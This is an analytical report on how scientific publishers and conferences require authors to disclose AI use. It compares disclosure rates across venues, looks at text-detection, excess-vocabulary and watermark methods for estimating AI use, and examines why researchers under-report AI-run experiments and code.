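| Springer Nature (*Nature*) | Use of generative AI | Not since 2026 | Yes | Methods and declaration | Free text | Yes |
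| *Science* | Uses on a list | Yes | Analysis and functional code | Methods or acknowledgments, plus cover letter | Free text with model version | All but the cover letter |
| Elsevier | More than basic checks | Spelling, grammar and punctuation only | Yes, in a separate place | Declaration for writing, Methods for research | Template for writing, free text for research | Yes |
| PLOS | New or revised content, or research support | Yes | Yes | Methods, acknowledgments or figure legend | Free text | Yes |
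| arXiv | Significant use | Not specified | By the field's own norms | The paper | Free text | Yes |
| NeurIPS | Important, original or non-standard use in the method | Yes | Only if it meets that test | Experimental setup | Free text | Accepted papers, others by choice |
| ICLR 2027 | 12 kinds of task | Yes, but disclosure recommended | Most, with code only recommended | Own section and submission form | Task list with free text | Section public for all submissions |
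| ICML 2026 | No duty on authors in its LLM policy | Not applicable | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### Why the statements cannot be added up

In the invented paper, the agent did everything from writing the training code to making the charts. At ICLR, the authors would have to disclose that AI implemented the methods, and probably that it interpreted results. In *Science*, they would describe the agent's coding and analysis in the Methods. In an Elsevier journal they would do much the same, but they might have nothing to put in the declaration before the references, so a program that checks only declarations would classify the paper as not using AI. At NeurIPS, they could argue in good faith that they have nothing to disclose, because the paper is about a method for removing duplicate documents and the agent is not part of that method.

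Combining disclosure statements from venues with different rules can show a trend even when AI's contribution hasn't changed. Suppose 1,000 teams a year write papers like this one and all of them follow the rules. In the first year, 500 submit to NeurIPS and disclose nothing, and 500 submit to ICLR and disclose the agent, so the combined disclosure rate is 50%. In the second year, 200 submit to NeurIPS and 800 to ICLR, and the rate rises to 80%.

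A forecaster could avoid this by following one venue over time, but only while its rules stay the same. In March 2026, Springer Nature's earlier guidance, *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, told authors they didn't need to declare AI-assisted copy editing. The current version tells them to declare it. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), a summary from August, contains the green, amber and red system, so the publisher was revising its approach by that summer. Declarations in its journals should rise from about then, regardless of how authors use AI. The rise may be gradual, because the entry for polishing language says only that disclosure "enhances trust and transparency", which some authors will read as optional.

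The gaps also affect code and data analysis, the work that a measure of research automation most needs to capture. NeurIPS exempts basic help with code, ICLR only recommends disclosing it, COPE's statement doesn't mention it and ICMJE's wording is unclear about it. Elsevier and *Science* do ask for it, but as free text in the Methods, which is hard to collect at scale. The disclosures that are easiest to collect would mostly show how many authors used AI to improve their prose.

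Even under the better rules, disclosures mostly record that AI took part in a task, not how much of it the AI did or how autonomously it worked. Elsevier asks authors to document "the extent of their oversight", and ICLR's sample statement suggests adding that two authors tested AI-written code, so some statements will describe human checking. Elsevier also advises authors to keep logs, prompts, outputs and drafts with tracked changes. Those files could show how much of the work an agent did and how often a person corrected it. They are the best evidence, but they aren't published, and authors share them only if an editor asks.

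Forecasters can still learn from these disclosures by following one venue over a period when its rules don't change. A rise in the number of authors there who report AI-designed experiments would be reasonable evidence that AI is moving into that task. ICLR's 2027 statements could be a good starting point if the conference keeps the same lists in later years. This evidence also depends on authors following the disclosure rules, which many don't do.

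### What happens to authors who don't disclose

COPE revised its retraction guidelines in 2025. The new text, quoted in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, recommends retracting papers with "any form of misrepresentation", such as fraud, fictitious authorship and "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence (AI)". ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* refers medical editors to the 2025 guidelines.

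That puts a missing AI statement on the same list as papers from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. In practice, the threshold for retraction is higher than the list suggests. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarises the criteria as "clear evidence" that findings are unreliable, misrepresented or fabricated, and it counts undisclosed AI as a form of misrepresentation. If concerns are credible but the evidence is inconclusive, the editor can publish an expression of concern, which warns readers of a possible problem.

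Clear evidence of undisclosed AI use is hard to get. A chatbot's stray remark left in the text may prove that AI wrote a paragraph, but a working analysis script usually looks the same whether a person or AI wrote it. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025) reports on a COPE discussion in which editors were unsure what to do when they suspected that an author had used AI without disclosing it. The threat of retraction is therefore more credible for careless writing than for code and analysis. If sanctions make authors more honest at all, they probably do so mainly about using AI for writing, which is weaker evidence of R&D automation than using it for code and analysis.

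Whether a use counts as undisclosed also depends on the venue. *PLOS ONE* allows authors to polish a manuscript with AI without saying so, but Springer Nature journals require them to disclose it. COPE can recommend retraction when authors hide AI's involvement, but it can't supply a common definition of what they have to disclose.

The ICLR conference's 2026 rules allowed organisers to desk-reject a paper, meaning turn it down without sending it to reviewers, if its authors failed to disclose their use of an LLM. After complaints about AI-generated papers and reviews that year, ICLR repeated that authors and reviewers had to disclose AI use and were responsible for what the AI produced.

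arXiv punishes something else. In May 2026 it announced one-year bans for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check an LLM's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, gave examples that 404 Media quotes, including invented references and a chatbot's offer to revise its own summary. Authors who let AI do everything and checked it carefully would not be at risk, and authors who disclosed AI use but left in an invented reference would be. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) found research-integrity experts in favour of the bans but doubtful that anyone could police them at scale.

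*Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), urges journals to monitor whether authors follow their AI policies and to report the results regularly. These reports would help forecasters more than tougher penalties would, because forecasters can correct for non-compliance only if they know how common it is.

### A conference that asked for AI authors

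The Agents4Science conference, which Stanford researchers organised in October 2025, reversed the usual rules by requiring an AI system as first author, with people as co-authors. It also used AI reviewers. AI involvement was the point of the event, so authors had no reason to hide it.

Every submission came with a checklist that divided the research into four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and carrying out the experiments, analysing and interpreting the data, and writing. Authors chose one of four grades for each stage. The lowest meant that people had done at least 95% of the work, the highest meant that AI had done at least 95%, and the boundary between the middle two was 50%. Authors could add an explanation, and a further question covered the limitations they had found in the AI.

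This is close to the record with automation levels described earlier, and it shows that a conference can collect such a record without much trouble. It records AI's share of each stage, which ICLR's list doesn't. It also grades experiments and writing separately, so a paper that AI only wrote up would look different from one that it also researched. The grades are still authors' own estimates, and a single grade covers both designing and carrying out an experiment, even though AI may be much better at one than the other.

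The 48 accepted papers can't show how automated science was in 2025. People entered because they had let AI lead a project or wanted to see whether it could, so a high grade reflects the invitation as much as ordinary research. The grades are more useful for comparing stages of research, since all the entrants had a reason to hand over as much as possible. If people still kept a stage for themselves, AI probably still needed help with it. Using the same checklist at ICLR every year would be far more useful.

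### Research that never reaches a journal

Disclosure rules apply only to submitted work, and much of the research at AI companies is never submitted. OpenAI announced its "research intern" in its own report, and Anthropic did the same with its project on weak supervisors. No editor required either company to say which parts AI had done, so each chose what to disclose.

Published papers are likely to understate how far automation has gone inside companies, and a better disclosure form wouldn't change that. Company researchers submit papers to the big conferences, so ICLR's statements will cover some of their work, but a company has good reason to keep a cheaper way of training models secret. Agents also do much of the everyday engineering, such as fixing experiments that crash, which is rarely worth a paper even when it saves weeks.

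## How much AI use goes undisclosed

The reporting rate measures how often authors follow the disclosure rules. It is the number of papers whose authors disclose using AI, divided by the number whose authors used it. Disclosure statements are fairly easy to count. The number of papers whose authors used AI is much harder to determine, because researchers have to estimate it from surveys or from the wording of the papers, and their estimates differ enormously.

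### How many papers disclose AI use

The best-known figure is that 0.1% of papers disclose the use of AI tools for writing. It comes from *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), which covered 5,114 highly ranked journals. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements disclosing such use and found 76.

About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. He and Bu estimated the share of AI-written text in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. That share grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. This is weak evidence that the policies failed. Of the journals that require disclosure, 96.8% allow AI for writing and editing, so their policies gave authors little reason to use it less. He and Bu also didn't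 know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers in the data.

The 0.1% figure is probably too low for journals in general. He and Bu could use only papers they could download, and two-thirds of their full texts came from journals where more than three-quarters of articles are open access. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) reduced this problem by using a mostly random sample of 12,866 engineering articles that included subscription journals. After weighting the sample to represent 1.8 million articles, Cokyasar estimated that 1.1% of articles in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025 stated that AI had helped with the writing.

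The share varied widely between publishers. In 2025 it was 7.0% at Elsevier, 2.2% at MDPI and 1.4% at Wiley, and the sample contained no disclosures from the American Chemical Society or the Royal Society of Chemistry. Elsevier, which supplies a template for its declaration, published 79 of the 98 articles with a statement. Cokyasar concludes that the overall share "largely records where authors are asked to declare".

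Authors disclose AI use more often when they submit a paper than the published literature suggests. BMJ Group, a medical publisher, began requiring disclosure in April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, examined 25,114 manuscripts that 49 of its journals received between April and November that year. Authors disclosed AI use for 1,431 of them, or 5.7%. They reported using it to improve their writing in 87% of those manuscripts, and to write code in only 15 manuscripts.

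The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), which publishes ten journals, also requires disclosure. Fewer than 25% of its authors disclosed their use of AI, according to a *Nature* report excerpted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). *Nature* also reported that in the first half of 2025, a detector flagged the abstracts of 36% of 7,177 manuscripts, while authors disclosed AI use in 9% of submissions.

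Disclosure is far more common in machine learning. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found disclosure statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, and in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. Both conferences ask authors about AI use. But the disclosures may not all be accurate. One statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions from different teams. It included an assurance that the language model had played no part in the ideas, methodology or experimental design. That may have been true of all 95 papers, but authors who copy a statement may not have checked whether it fits their work.

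Economists have also begun to disclose AI use in working papers, which they circulate before journal publication. In *AI and the research assistant*, Fourie (2026) followed 24 series of these papers and found that the share disclosing AI use rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about one in five between July and October 2026.

| Papers | Period | Share disclosing AI use | What counted as disclosure |
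|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked journals, mostly open access | 2023 to early 2025 | 0.1% | Writing help, in the published text |
| Engineering journals | 2025 | 3.7% | Writing help, in the published text |
| BMJ Group submissions | April to November 2024 | 5.7% | Any use, at submission |
| AACR submissions | First half of 2025 | 9% | Use in preparing the manuscript, at submission |
| Economics working papers | July to October 2026 | About 20% | Any use in producing the paper |
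| EMNLP accepted papers | 2025 | 40% | Any use, in the paper or checklist |
| ICLR submissions | 2026 conference | 64% | Any use, in the paper |

Machine-learning researchers may well use AI more than oncologists do, but they can't use it hundreds of times more. Most of the spread in disclosure rates must therefore come from differences in what authors have to disclose, whether a form prompts them, and whether their answer appears in the paper.

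### What researchers report in surveys

Surveys suggest that most researchers use AI. Cokyasar cites an August 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which 84% of 2,430 researchers used AI tools in their work, up from 57% a year earlier. When Springer Nature surveyed over 10,000 researchers in March 2026, almost half said they often used AI to edit text and gather information.

These numbers can't be compared directly with disclosure rates, because surveys count researchers and disclosure rates count papers. AlFayyad and colleagues set their 5.7% disclosure rate against surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers used AI, and suggest that authors may be underreporting. That is probably true, but the different units also affect the gap. Suppose 100 researchers each write five papers a year without co-authors, and 80 of them use AI on one paper each. In a survey, 80% would report using AI, although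 only 80 of the 500 papers, or 16%, involved it. Co-authorship raises the share of papers that involve AI, because a paper with six authors counts if any one of them used it.

Questions about particular tasks are more informative. *Nature* polled about 5,000 researchers and found that relatively few had used AI to prepare manuscripts, and that those who had often didn't disclose it (Library Learning Space, 2025). According to Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, about 28% of respondents had used AI for editing and 8% for a first draft, and around half of all use went undisclosed, rising to more than three-quarters among PhD students and other early-career researchers.

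That implies a reporting rate of about 50%, which is far above anything in the published literature. Gray found visible disclosures in 1,551 of about 2.6 million articles from 2024 in the Web of Science database, or 0.06%. If AI had helped with 10% of those articles, the reporting rate would be 0.6%. Some of the gap comes from disclosures that authors make only in cover letters or submission forms, and some probably comes from survey respondents who remember being more open than they were.

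### Estimating AI use from the text

Chatbots overuse certain words. Cokyasar found that *underscore*, for example, appeared 24 times as often in engineering abstracts from 2023 to 2025 as expected from its earlier trend. A general shift towards formal prose is unlikely to explain the increase, because four other formal words used for comparison, including *moreover* and *state-of-the-art*, together appeared about 16% less often than expected.

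The *excess vocabulary* method turns such changes into an estimate of how many papers used AI. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) applied it to 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. They extended each word's trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how many papers would contain it without chatbots. For December 2025, the trend predicted that the word *these* would appear in 33% of abstracts. It appeared in 50%, so AI must have added it to at least 17% of them.

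A better minimum takes into account that some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained the word anyway. Let *p* be the predicted share of papers with the word, *q* the observed share, *m* the share among AI-assisted papers, and *b* the fraction of papers that used AI. Then:

q = (1 − b) × p + b × m

Solving for *b* gives (q − p) / (m − p). Nobody can observe *m*, but it can't be more than 1, so *b* is at least (q − p) / (1 − p). For *these*, this minimum is 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%.

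Counting a single word still misses many AI-assisted papers, so Holzwarth and colleagues counted papers that contained at least one of a large set of marker words. Nearly every AI-assisted paper contains at least one, which brings *m* close to 1 and the minimum close to the true share. They estimate that 77% of the papers from 2025 had some part written or edited with AI's help, as did 89% of those from December.

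In a simulation, the method recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But the simulation supplied the frequency of each word in human writing, whereas with real data that frequency has to be forecast, and the result depends heavily on the forecast. With one fixed set of marker words, 83% of papers contained at least one in 2022 and 95% did in 2025, from which the method estimates 68% AI use. If people had picked up the words from reading chatbot prose, so that 88% of papers would now contain one without any AI help, the same formula would give 58%. Authors who deliberately avoid the marker words lower the estimate.

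Marker words also become outdated. In engineering abstracts, their overall frequency peaked in June 2025 and fell by about 12% by December, but Cokyasar found that the mix changed too. Between the two halves of the year, use of *showcase* fell by 34% while use of *paradigm* rose by 78%. A forecaster using an old word list could easily mistake a change in chatbot vocabulary for a fall in AI use.

*Mixture estimates*, the second approach, measure *m* instead of assuming that it is close to 1. Researchers have a chatbot write or revise many texts, count the words in them, and find the blend of human and AI writing that best matches the real papers. If a word appears in 2% of human sentences, 10% of AI sentences and 4% of the sentences in a journal, the best match is 25% AI. The actual calculation fits many words at once. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang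 and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to 1.1 million papers, and He and Bu adopted it for their main estimate.

This method's weakness is that its estimates depend on which chatbot and instructions produced the AI samples. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two teams that studied computer-science abstracts from early 2024 and produced estimates of 18% and 35%.

Both methods describe a large group of papers and can't identify which ones used AI. Researchers can try to identify them with *per-paper detectors*, classifiers that are trained on human and AI writing and score each text separately. *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (Nanyang Technological University, 2026) reports that Richard She used a detector called Pangram and found at least one AI-written passage in 12.4% of the 2025 biomedical papers he analysed.

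The estimates of 12.4% and 77% cover the same field and year. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from what each method counts. A detector flags passages that read as if AI wrote them, while the excess-vocabulary method also counts papers in which a chatbot changed a few words. A reporting rate is therefore hard to interpret without a definition of AI use. If 5% of papers disclosed AI use, the reporting rate would be 40% by the first estimate and 6% by the second.

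### Correcting for a detector's errors

A detector misses some AI-assisted papers and wrongly flags some that people wrote alone. Its *sensitivity* is the fraction of AI-assisted papers that it flags, and its *specificity* is the fraction of other papers that it correctly leaves alone. The share it flags is a combination of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

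Rearranging this gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A detector's specificity is easy to measure because papers from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contain almost no chatbot prose. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran the AACR's detector on 18,467 abstracts submitted between 2021 and the third quarter of 2022. It flagged 40, a false-alarm rate of 0.22%, or a specificity of 99.78%.

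Sensitivity is much harder to measure, because nobody has a large collection of ordinary papers known to have used AI. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) provides a rough estimate from articles in *JAMA Network Open*. Its detector flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors had disclosed using a language model. Some of those authors may have used AI too lightly to reach the detector's threshold of 10% AI text. The 40% figure is therefore probably too low as an estimate of sensitivity to AI-written passages, but it may be about right for sensitivity to any AI use.

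If the sensitivity was 80%, the AACR's figures for the first half of 2025 imply a true share of (0.36 + 0.9978 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.9978 − 1) = 0.3578 / 0.7978, or 45%, compared with the measured 36%. The table shows the true share for other sensitivities, and the 9% of submissions that disclosed AI use divided by each of those shares.

| Assumed sensitivity | True share of manuscripts using AI | Reporting rate |
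|---|---|---|
| 95% | 38% | 24% |
| 80% | 45% | 20% |
| 60% | 60% | 15% |
| 40% | 90% | 10% |

Even in the most favourable row, about three-quarters of AI use goes undisclosed, at a publisher that requires disclosure. The last row is an extreme case, partly because its sensitivity figure comes from a different set of papers. The detector also checked only the abstracts, so counting authors who used AI elsewhere in the manuscript would raise the true share and lower the reporting rate further.

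False alarms hardly affect these results, but they matter when AI use is rare. In the *JAMA Network Open* study, the monthly false-alarm rate reached 2.2% before chatbots became popular. If a detector with that rate flagged 3% of papers in early 2023, nearly three-quarters of the flags would be mistakes. By March 2025, the study's detector flagged 11.2% of papers, and the main problem was the papers it missed. With a specificity of 97.8% and a sensitivity of 40%, the corrected share for that month is 24%, about twice the flagged share.

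The correction assumes that the detector's sensitivity stays the same, which is doubtful over several years. If newer models write more like people, the detector will miss more of their text, and the flagged share could level off while AI use keeps rising.

### More use or more candour

Forecasters would like to read a rise in disclosure as a rise in AI use. The difficulty is that the disclosed share is a product of two unknowns:

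disclosed share = AI use × reporting rate

If 50% of papers use AI and 10% of those disclose it, then 5% of all papers disclose AI use. That share would double to 10% if every paper used AI and the disclosure rate stayed the same, or if AI use stayed the same and the disclosure rate rose to 20%.

In He and Bu's data, the share of papers disclosing AI use rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. They estimate that actual use in the first quarter of 2025 was roughly 40 times the disclosed share, which implies that about 17% of papers used AI and about 2.5% of those disclosed it.

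The 43-fold rise could have happened in very different ways, depending on how common AI use was at the start. The rows below are hypothetical, but each exactly reproduces the disclosed shares that He and Bu found.

| AI use in early 2023 | Reporting rate in early 2023 | Growth in use by early 2025 | Growth in reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2.5% | 43-fold | None |
| 2% | 0.5% | 8.6-fold | 5-fold |
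| 5% | 0.2% | 3.4-fold | 12.5-fold |

AI use was certainly low in early 2023, since many papers published then were finished before ChatGPT came out. That makes the last row less likely, but it doesn't show which of the first two is correct.

The series also rests on very few disclosures. He and Bu's sample includes 40,497 papers from 2023, or about 10,000 per quarter, so a disclosed share of 0.01% is a single paper. The sample for 2025 has only 4,513 papers, and 0.43% of those is at most 19. If two or three more papers had disclosed AI use in early 2023, the 43-fold rise would have been closer to 10-fold or 15-fold. The direction of the trend is believable, especially since other studies agree with it, but its slope is too uncertain to extrapolate from.

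More recent data suggests that disclosure is now rising more because AI users report it more often than because use is growing. In engineering articles, the disclosed share grew 3.4-fold between 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate of AI use in biomedical papers rose from 52% to 77%, or 1.5-fold. If use grew at a similar rate in engineering, the share of AI-using papers that disclose it must have more than doubled. The exact split is uncertain because the comparison crosses fields. But once three-quarters of papers use AI, use can grow by at most another third, so any larger rise in disclosure has to come from authors becoming more willing to disclose or journals asking more clearly.

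Authors can also become less likely to disclose AI use, for instance if they come to see it as too ordinary to mention. To separate changes in disclosure from changes in use, a forecaster needs an estimate of use that doesn't depend on disclosure and that covers the same papers and kind of use as the disclosures.

### What text detection misses

Text-based methods supply that estimate only for writing. If an agent designs an experiment, writes the code and analyses the results, but a person writes the paper, the text may contain no trace of the agent. An agent ran all 40 experiments for the invented paper on near-duplicate documents, but a perfect detector would classify the paper as human work because Rao wrote it almost unaided. A paper whose authors did all the research themselves but had a chatbot polish every paragraph would probably count as AI-assisted.

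In the economics working papers, disclosed AI use and detected AI use overlap little. A text detector flagged only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use, and only about one in eight of the flagged papers had a disclosure. About four in five of the disclosures that Fourie could assess mentioned coding, data work, analysis or similar tasks, rather than writing alone. The acknowledgements in Fourie's own paper credit Gemini 4 Argon with drafting the text and GPT-6 Astra with helping to prepare the code. A text detector could at most flag the drafting.

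AI uses that leave no trace in a paper's prose may also be the ones associated with changes in the research itself. Fourie compared papers by the same economist and found that economists thanked an average of 0.68 more named research assistants in papers that disclosed AI help with tasks such as coding and data work. These papers were also longer, mostly because of their appendices. Papers with AI-like prose showed no consistent difference in either respect. One explanation is that AI makes extra analyses easier, so economists take on bigger projects. Another is that teams that keep careful records are more likely to mention both their assistants and their AI tools.

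Looking for AI prose in particular sections doesn't solve the problem. Holzwarth and colleagues compared passages of equal length from December 2025 and estimated that AI had helped write 68% of the discussion passages and 32% of the methods passages. By this estimate, authors used AI less to describe their methods, but they may still have used it heavily for the experiments themselves.

A reporting rate for writing can't simply be applied to code either. Of the ICLR 2026 submissions, 64% included a disclosure about AI use. Among those, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper and 16.1% mentioned creating or editing code, so about 10% of all submissions disclosed AI help with code. If half the teams actually used AI for code, about one in five of them disclosed it. If 90% did, about one in nine disclosed it. The wording of the papers can't show how many teams used AI for code, so an estimate would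 have to come from the code itself or from the logs of the tools that produced it.

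## Why researchers under-report AI use and what could change it

A paper's wording can't show whether AI wrote the code, so forecasters depend largely on authors to report it. But for many authors, it is safer not to. Their reasons lead them to hide some uses of AI much more than others, which matters to anyone who uses the data.

### The author's choice

Suppose an author cares only about their career. They will disclose AI use if:

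chance of getting caught × penalty > cost of disclosing

The drawbacks of disclosing AI use include a lower chance of acceptance, less credit for the work and the effort of writing the statement. The figures below are invented. They use a scale on which one accepted paper is worth 100, so a 4 in the first row means that disclosure lowers the chance of acceptance by four percentage points.

| | AI polished the text | An agent ran the experiments |
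|---|---|---|
| Lower chance of acceptance | 0 | 4 |
| Lost credit | 0.5 | 2 |
| Effort | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total cost of disclosing | 1 | 7 |
| Chance of getting caught | 2% | 0.5% |
| Penalty | 100 | 300 |
| Expected penalty | 2 | 1.5 |
| Better choice | Disclose | Stay silent |

With these numbers, authors would disclose using AI for polishing but hide their use of an agent, even though agent use matters far more for measuring automation. They would disclose the agent only if the chance of getting caught rose above 7 in 300, or 2.3%.

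Authors also care about honesty. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found disclosures in most ICLR 2026 submissions even though enforcement was not strict. Wanting to be honest has the same effect as reducing the downsides of disclosure, and the strength of that wish varies between authors. So the inequality can't predict what any one author will do, but it does suggest which uses of AI are most likely to go unreported.

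### What disclosure costs

Schilke and Reimann found in *The transparency dilemma* (2025) that people who admit to using AI are trusted less. Their 13 experiments included more than 5,000 people, such as students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), they explain that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work seems less legitimate once its author mentions AI. The loss of trust was only slightly smaller among people with a positive view of technology.

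Requiring every author to disclose AI use may not remove the stigma. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure lowered trust whether it was mandatory or voluntary, and that rewording it didn't help. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a similar "AI penalty" in a preregistered experiment with 547 people, both for messages that AI wrote and for messages it only helped with. However, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, found that some AI disclosures did not lower trust.

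None of these experiments tested peer review. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (Li, 2026) cites another experiment in which disclosing AI help lowered ratings of a text's quality and made them more variable, especially when AI had generated the content. But experts may react differently from the general public. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which machine-learning experts rated abstracts written by people, written by AI, or edited by AI. Experts who knew which was which rated all three kinds higher than experts who had to guess, so suspicion of AI use seems to have lowered their ratings more than disclosure did.

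Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* tested AI reviewers, which conferences have begun to use. The researchers took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, changed only the AI-use statement, and had six AI systems rate each version from 0 to 10. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change the ratings compared with stating that no AI was used. When the statement credited an AI agent with planning and running the experiments, three of the six systems gave significantly lower ratings, by 0.11 to 0.48 points on average. All six gave lower ratings when the statement attributed all the work to AI.

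A small drop in rating can still get a paper rejected. The researchers simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer ranks the papers and the top 27.4% are accepted. Among papers that would have been accepted, disclosing an agent raised the rejection rate by 8 to 18 percentage points over what a second review would produce by chance. For a paper with an average chance of acceptance, this lowers that chance by at least 0.274 × 8, or about 2 percentage points, and by about 5 at the upper end. The invented figure of 4 is therefore plausible for a conference that relied on one of the three stricter AI reviewers. Real conferences combine several reviews, which would probably dilute the effect.

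Authors' fears also matter, whether or not they are justified. Avi Staiman, who runs a company that edits researchers' manuscripts, has trained more than 30,000 researchers in using AI. In The Scholarly Kitchen, he names fear as their main reason for not disclosing AI use, since a paper passes several gatekeepers and one who dislikes AI can be enough to block it. In Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026), He and Bu suggest the same explanation. Staiman relies on conversations, while He and Bu are conjecturing, so neither account shows how much of the under-reporting is due to fear.

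### How likely authors are to get caught

Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when someone else exposes AI use than when the user admits it. An author who expected exposure would therefore do better to disclose, but most authors have little reason to expect it. In *The Great AI Witch Hunt*, Hadan and colleagues (2024) showed text samples to 17 peer reviewers from leading human-computer interaction conferences, who consistently struggled to tell human writing from AI-assisted writing. Staiman adds that some authors know publishers don't check carefully and are willing to take the risk.

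Watermarks could raise the chance that researchers who don't disclose their AI use are caught. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in an AI system's choice of words. The EU's AI Act now requires companies to make AI-generated text identifiable by software, and older models must comply by 2 December 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Anthropic says in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that it watermarks text from supported models worldwide, including its coding agent's output.

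So far, the watermarks are easy to defeat. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) when set to allow 1% false alarms. After a quarter of the words are changed, it catches 17%.

Few editors could run such a check anyway. Scott Aaronson, who used to work at OpenAI, said he was "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*). Anthropic offers its detector to approved groups, such as independent researchers and educational organisations, and warns that a watermark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or only proofread it. Watermarks may improve estimates of how many papers contain AI text, but they will rarely reveal that an agent ran the experiments,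 because its work appears in the paper as numbers in a table.

### Authors who don't know what to report

Some authors don't report AI use simply because they don't realise they should. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found AI disclosure policies at only 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences. Most of those 35 conferences borrowed from the policies of four professional societies, none of which specified what details a disclosure should contain.

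The same paper surveyed 109 computer scientists, who rated how necessary it is to disclose AI use in 21 tasks, on a scale from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always necessary). Generating synthetic datasets scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, but writing or editing code scored only 2.96. On average, ratings rose by 0.49 when AI did most of the work with loose checking, and fell by 0.44 when a person did most of it. Researchers agree with forecasters that heavy use matters more, but many don't think AI-written code needs to be disclosed.

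One early-career researcher told Staiman that he doesn't report AI use if AI only speeds up a task he could have done himself. This rule is reasonable for assigning credit but not for measuring automation, which requires counting those tasks. If everyone followed it, more skilled researchers would report less automation because they could have done more of the tasks themselves.

Other authors may not notice that they are using AI, because companies have built it into search engines, email and word processors. These uses are mostly minor, so failing to report them has little effect on forecasts.

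### Why the bias isn't constant

The rate at which authors report AI use depends on what the AI did, so a forecaster can't correct the totals with a single number. Suppose 600 papers used AI only for writing and 100 used it as an agent, and that authors disclose half of the writing help but only a fifth of the agent use. Disclosed uses would include 300 for writing and 20 for agents, so agents would make up 6% of disclosed uses, compared with 14% of actual uses. Authors can also disclose AI use but understate it, for instance by writing that AI "assisted" with experiments it ran alone.

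Willingness to disclose AI use may also depend on a researcher's field and native language. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* cites a survey in which researchers in quantitative and experimental fields, such as computer science, were more open to both using AI and disclosing it. The paper also warns that authors who disclose AI translation may reveal that they aren't native English speakers, and so expose themselves to reviewers' prejudice. This risk falls mostly on authors in countries where few people grow up speaking English. Differences in disclosed AI use between countries could therefore reflect how safe authors feel admitting it as much as how often they use it.

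As AI use becomes normal, the stigma may fade, although Schilke and Reimann don't know whether it will. Disclosure would also hurt each author less if more of them did it. A conference that accepts a fixed share of papers ranks them against one another, so an author who discloses alone falls in the ranking. If everyone disclosed and lost the same number of points, the ranking wouldn't change. Disclosure could therefore stay low for years and then rise quickly once enough authors joined in, and a forecaster might mistake the jump for a surge in automation.

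Familiarity could also make authors report less. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* cites a survey of 777 researchers that identified the normalisation of AI as a possible reason for not disclosing it. Staiman thinks that for early adopters, recording every use of AI is becoming like recording every Google search. If so, reporting would fall first among the heaviest users, including machine-learning researchers.

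### Detailed disclosure or a promise of responsibility

Critics of the current rules agree that vague requirements don't work, but disagree on what should replace them. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* recommends more structured rules, much like ICLR's for 2027, with a list of tasks that authors must, should or may disclose and a template for the statement.

Staiman thinks requiring more detail is a mistake. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics*, he argues that publishers collect prompts and screenshots that editors have neither the time nor the expertise to evaluate. He would instead have authors attest that they take full responsibility for the work, that AI did not replace their judgement in analytical decisions, and that the work meets the journal's standards for reproducibility. Under his proposal, journals would punish fabricated data or unreproducible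 results, but not undisclosed help with writing.

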